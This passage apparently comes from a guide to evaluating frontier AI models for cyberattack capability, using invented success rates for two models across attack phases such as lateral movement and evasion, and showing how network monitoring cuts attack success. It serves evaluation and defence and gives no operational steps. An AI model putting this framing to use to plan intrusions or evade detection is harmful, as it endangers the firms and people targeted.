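An attacker can make twenty tries at one firm only if the firm doesn't stop it. Suppose instead that the security team ends the attack as soon as it notices it, by closing the way in. On each try, A succeeds 3.1% of the time and gets caught 80% of the time. The remaining 17% of tries fail unnoticed, so A can try again. A's overall chance of succeeding before it gets caught is 3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 80), or about 3.7%, hardly better than its chance on a single try. B gets caught on 35% of tries, and its overall chance is about 18%.

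If nobody monitors the network, the models no longer need to evade detection. Over twenty independent tries, A then has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, and B has a 92% chance. In this example, whether the firm has a good security team matters much more than which model the attacker uses.

A security team at one firm doesn't protect the others. If a criminal attacks each of 20 firms once, the original 47% and 79% still apply, unless the firm that catches him warns the rest in time.

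### Labels for A and B

Each of the descriptions below is a fair account of the invented test results.

| Description | Model A | Model B | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill label | Solves 65% of practitioner-level tasks | Solves 65% of practitioner-level tasks | Every difference between the models, and whether either can complete an attack |
| Phase profile | Succeeds 80 to 90% of the time at four phases, 30% at lateral movement and 20% at evasion | Succeeds 65% of the time at all six phases | Whether failures share a cause, whether the model can link the phases, what each phase costs an attacker |
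| Tier statement | Could greatly help a criminal group that can already move through networks and hide | Could act alone as an opportunistic criminal who rarely succeeds but has many targets | The success rates, the target's defences, what the attacker could do without AI, and who supplies money and servers |

The skill label depends on how the tester combines the scores. If "practitioner-level" required at least 50% in every phase, only B would qualify. If the label depended on a model's best phase, A would look stronger.

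The tier statements require more judgement than the other descriptions. A tester who ran A only on its own might write that it is "below the level of an opportunistic criminal", which would be true of A working alone but not of A used by a skilled gang.

### What a report of a cyber test should state

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, compares an attacker's abilities and resources to a ladder. Attackers already have some rungs, such as skill, money or access, and AI adds others. The danger depends on whether the ladder then reaches the harmful outcome. Musheno lists six things that a test of a dangerous ability should measure. The right-hand column applies them to Model A and the less skilled version of the criminal.

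| What to measure | Invented entry for Model A |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome | Theft of tender documents from a sixty-person firm with a security team |
| The attacker and what he already has | A criminal who never fails at lateral movement or evasion but succeeds at each other phase 40% of the time |
| The bottleneck that AI removes or weakens | Initial access and credential access, where success rises from 40% to 80% |
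| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise | Complete attacks rise from 2.6% to 52%; concealment is unchanged; the test didn't measure time saved |
| The human help and physical limits that remain | The criminal must do lateral movement and evasion in every attack, so his time limits the number of victims |
| The benefit to defenders | The firm could use A to look for ways into its own network, where A's weakness at evasion wouldn't matter |

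A table for a novice would look very different, because a novice couldn't do the lateral movement and evasion. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model.

The list doesn't explicitly include the target's defences, although they changed the results more than anything else in the example. A report should therefore state whether anyone was watching the network and what happened when they noticed an attack. Like *RangeFactory*, it should also give the share of attempts that completed the attack and how far the others got. It should give the results for each phase too. With A's phase results, a security team would know to concentrate on detecting intruders and stopping them from moving between machines.

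The report should also give the number of attempts and the token limit. AISI found that about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens. The Frontier Model Forum recommends proper controls and an analysis of statistical uncertainty. Without that analysis, a tester could wrongly conclude that models A and B were equally harmless. In ten attempts at the whole attack, A would have a 73% chance of failing every time and B a 46% chance, so the tester could easily see no successes from either.
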